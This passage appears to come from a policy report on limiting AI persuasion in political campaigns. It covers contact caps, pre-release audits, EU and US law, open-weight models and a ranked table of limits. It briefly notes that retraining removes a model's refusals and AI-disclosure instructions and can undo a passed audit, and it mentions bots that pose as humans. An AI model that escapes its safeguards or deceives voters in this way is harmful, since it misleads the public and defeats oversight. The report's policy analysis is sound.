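One possible limit is a cap on how many people a campaign's AI may contact. At the reply rates of the campaign that Tadepalli cites, 100,000 automated texts would change the minds of perhaps 36 to 71 people. A cap at that level would prevent very little persuasion by any one campaign, but it would matter if hundreds of campaigns were texting the same voters.

Regulators could instead limit how fast and how much a chatbot writes, the restriction that eliminated AI's lead over coached debaters. But this would weaken true arguments as well as false ones, and it might not weaken calls to action.

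The level of a cap on AI outreach determines which campaigns it hurts. Suppose persuading each voter costs $60 with AI and $100 without, roughly in line with the earlier estimates. A campaign with $60,000 can persuade 1,000 people with AI, and one with $6 million can persuade 100,000. Under a complete ban on AI outreach, both would persuade 40 percent fewer people. If the law let each campaign persuade 1,000 people with AI, the small campaign would lose nothing, while the large one would persuade 60,400 in total. A real law would have to cap contacts, because nobody could cap persuaded voters directly. The large campaign's obvious response would be to split into a hundred small campaigns, each with its own allowance.

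### Auditing models trained to persuade

An audit before release could show whether training has made a model unusually persuasive and whether its claims have become less accurate. The results may not hold for a version released months later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

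Auditors would also need to choose a human benchmark. In a test on immigration, Chen and colleagues compared models from four companies with a human advocate in a video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. People could talk with the chatbot for up to 500 seconds. This is a reasonable way to compare a chatbot with a campaign advertisement, but it can't show that a model is more persuasive than a person who has equally long to talk.

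Audits are cheap for large companies. If opinions vary as much as they did in the Massachusetts experiment, an auditor would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two models. Paying them $12 an hour for 15 minutes would cost about $9,400, excluding fees and staff. An AI company could easily afford that, but a volunteer who adapts a free model might give up. Campaigns would pay nothing unless they trained their own models. The main weakness of audits is that someone can retrain a model after it passes.

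### European law

The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission. It covers campaigns about legislation as well as elections, so it applies to paid advertising for a law against superintelligence, but not to opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Each advertisement must name its sponsor, and an accompanying notice must give the amount spent. In the three months before a vote, most foreign sponsors can't buy advertising about it.

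A campaign can target people online only if it uses data that came from them and they have explicitly consented to the use of that data for political advertising. It can't profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions or religion, and it has to disclose any use of AI to choose the audience. Parties and nonprofits don't have to meet these conditions when they write to their own members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to choose which of them to contact. Members mostly agree with their party already, so this exemption allows one-sided messaging that can widen a divide.

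The EU's rules on political advertising give small publishers lighter reporting duties, but small campaigns lost a cheap way to reach people when Google and Meta decided to stop running political advertisements in the EU. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an encyclopedia article, also reports warnings that the rules may chill speech about abortion or domestic violence connected with legislation.

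Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that this regulation doesn't govern chatbots. But its definition includes messages spread "by any means", so a regulator might try to apply it to a paid campaign chatbot. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), applies to AI directly. The dates below include the changes that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made in July 2026.

| AI Act rule | What it covers | Start date |
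|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | February 2, 2025 |
| Notice that a chatbot is AI | Chatbots, unless their nature is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks | AI-generated text, images, audio and video | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for older systems |
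| High-risk duties | Systems intended to influence elections, referendums or voting | December 2, 2027 |

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation will rarely apply to ordinary campaigning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes four conditions that a regulator must establish, plus a causal link between the technique and the effect. Recital 29, in the Act's introduction, adds that lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. If a companion chatbot secretly promoted a party, a regulator would still have to show that the deception caused significant harm or was likely to.

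The high-risk rules could do more, because they require providers to assess risks before putting a system on the market. But under *Recital 62*, they don't cover tools for organizing a campaign if voters never see the output directly. They will also take effect too late for the French presidential election due in spring 2027. They cover only voting, so they don't apply to a chatbot that lobbies the public for a treaty on superintelligence.

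The mandatory notice that a chatbot is AI resembles the label that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The political advertising rules are closer to the disclosure that worked, since they at least require that people be told that someone is trying to influence them and who is paying.

### American law

California's 2018 bot law prohibits misleading people into thinking an automated account is human in order to influence an election or sell something, but it allows bots that identify themselves. The law doesn't cover deception aimed at legislation or regulation, such as the rules on chip exports, or fake accounts that people run by hand. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI when a reasonable person might think they were human, but it doesn't require them to reveal a political purpose.

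More than 20 states also have laws on deceptive AI images, video or audio in elections. Texas, for example, made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. Such laws are vulnerable in court. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive election content for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

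The Supreme Court's decisions treat the various limits very differently:

- In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of nine justices upheld disclosure rules for election advertising. That helps the case for making campaign chatbots name their sponsors.
- In *McIntyre* (1995), the Court protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. A rule that abolished anonymity would be hard to defend.
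- In *Buckley* (1976), it struck down limits on campaign spending because they reduced the quantity of political speech. A cap on AI conversations invites the same objection.
- In *Barr* (2020), it left a ban on most robocalls to cell phones in place, including political ones. Some limits on automated contact can therefore survive if they don't single out particular subjects.

The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that the robocall restrictions cover AI-generated voices, so a campaign usually needs consent before having an AI voice call someone's cell phone. Texting a list of voters is legally easier because the Supreme Court read the federal definition of an automatic dialing system narrowly in 2021.

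### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are available to download. Anyone with a suitable computer can run the model privately and retrain it. The developer can't see the conversations, close the user's account or withdraw the copy. Retraining can remove refusals the developer built in, and the user can delete an instruction to disclose that the speaker is an AI.

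Commercial safeguards are easy to avoid because a small open model can be as persuasive as a far larger commercial one. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the gain in persuasiveness from their reward model a lower bound, because it chose only among replies written under the same persuasion strategy. If anyone published a reward model like theirs, others could copy it at almost no cost.

The law still applies to someone who uses an open model. The AI Act exempts open-source systems, but not those that fall under its rules on manipulation, transparency or high risk. But it is hard to find the person responsible, who may be abroad. If investigators find an illegal campaign, punishing those behind it won't take the model out of circulation.

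Limits are easier to enforce on the channels that carry messages to people. A campaign with a private model still needs phone numbers, social media accounts, an app or advertising space. American phone companies already require organizations that send bulk texts to register. They could block unregistered senders without knowing which model wrote a message, though this wouldn't help when someone seeks out a chatbot on an obscure website.

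Restricting open models would hinder some advocacy and research. Small campaigns can use these models without paying an AI company or accepting its political rules, and independent researchers can study them without a company's permission.

### Which limits are worth their cost

The table ranks the limits by how much escalation each might prevent relative to how much legitimate advocacy it restricts. The order is a judgment, because experiments have measured how some limits affect opinions, but none has measured their effect on escalation.

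| Rank and limit | Link | Evidence | Main way around it | Small campaigns compared with rich ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban fake people | Reach, division | Real cases, but no test of a ban | Pay real people to post | Little cost to either if honest; the rich can pay posters |
| 2. Disclose sponsor and purpose | Shift | Showing a chatbot's instructions halved its effect; an AI label did nothing | Lie or stay silent | Harder on those without canvassers |
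| 3. Restrict personal data | Division | Indirect | Target places or members | Harder on new groups with short lists |
| 4. Warn users | Shift | Cut persuasion by a quarter to a half | Hard to evade, but may wear off | Harder on those that rely on chatbots |
| 5. Audit persuasive models | Shift | Tests can detect changes, but no test of audits as a safeguard | Retrain the model later | No cost unless they train models, when the small pay relatively more |
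| 6. Cap volume | Reach | Slowing AI removed its lead; contact caps untested | Split into many groups | A high cap spares the small; a total ban hurts both |

A ban on fake people comes first because honest advocates don't need them, even though no one has measured its benefits. Disclosure has better experimental support, but it also weakens honest arguments. Data restrictions come third because, unlike disclosure, they address division directly, although they make it harder for new movements to find supporters.

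The order of the last three is less certain. Warnings let campaigns say what they like, but may weaken corrections and attempts at reconciliation as much as propaganda. Audits restrict advocacy even less, but they can't stop anyone from retraining an open model. If open models became much less persuasive than commercial ones, audits should rank higher. Volume caps come last because they restrict truthful campaigns as much as dishonest ones. A cap high enough to affect only very large campaigns would be easier to justify, particularly if AI outreach became common enough to crowd out other political messages.
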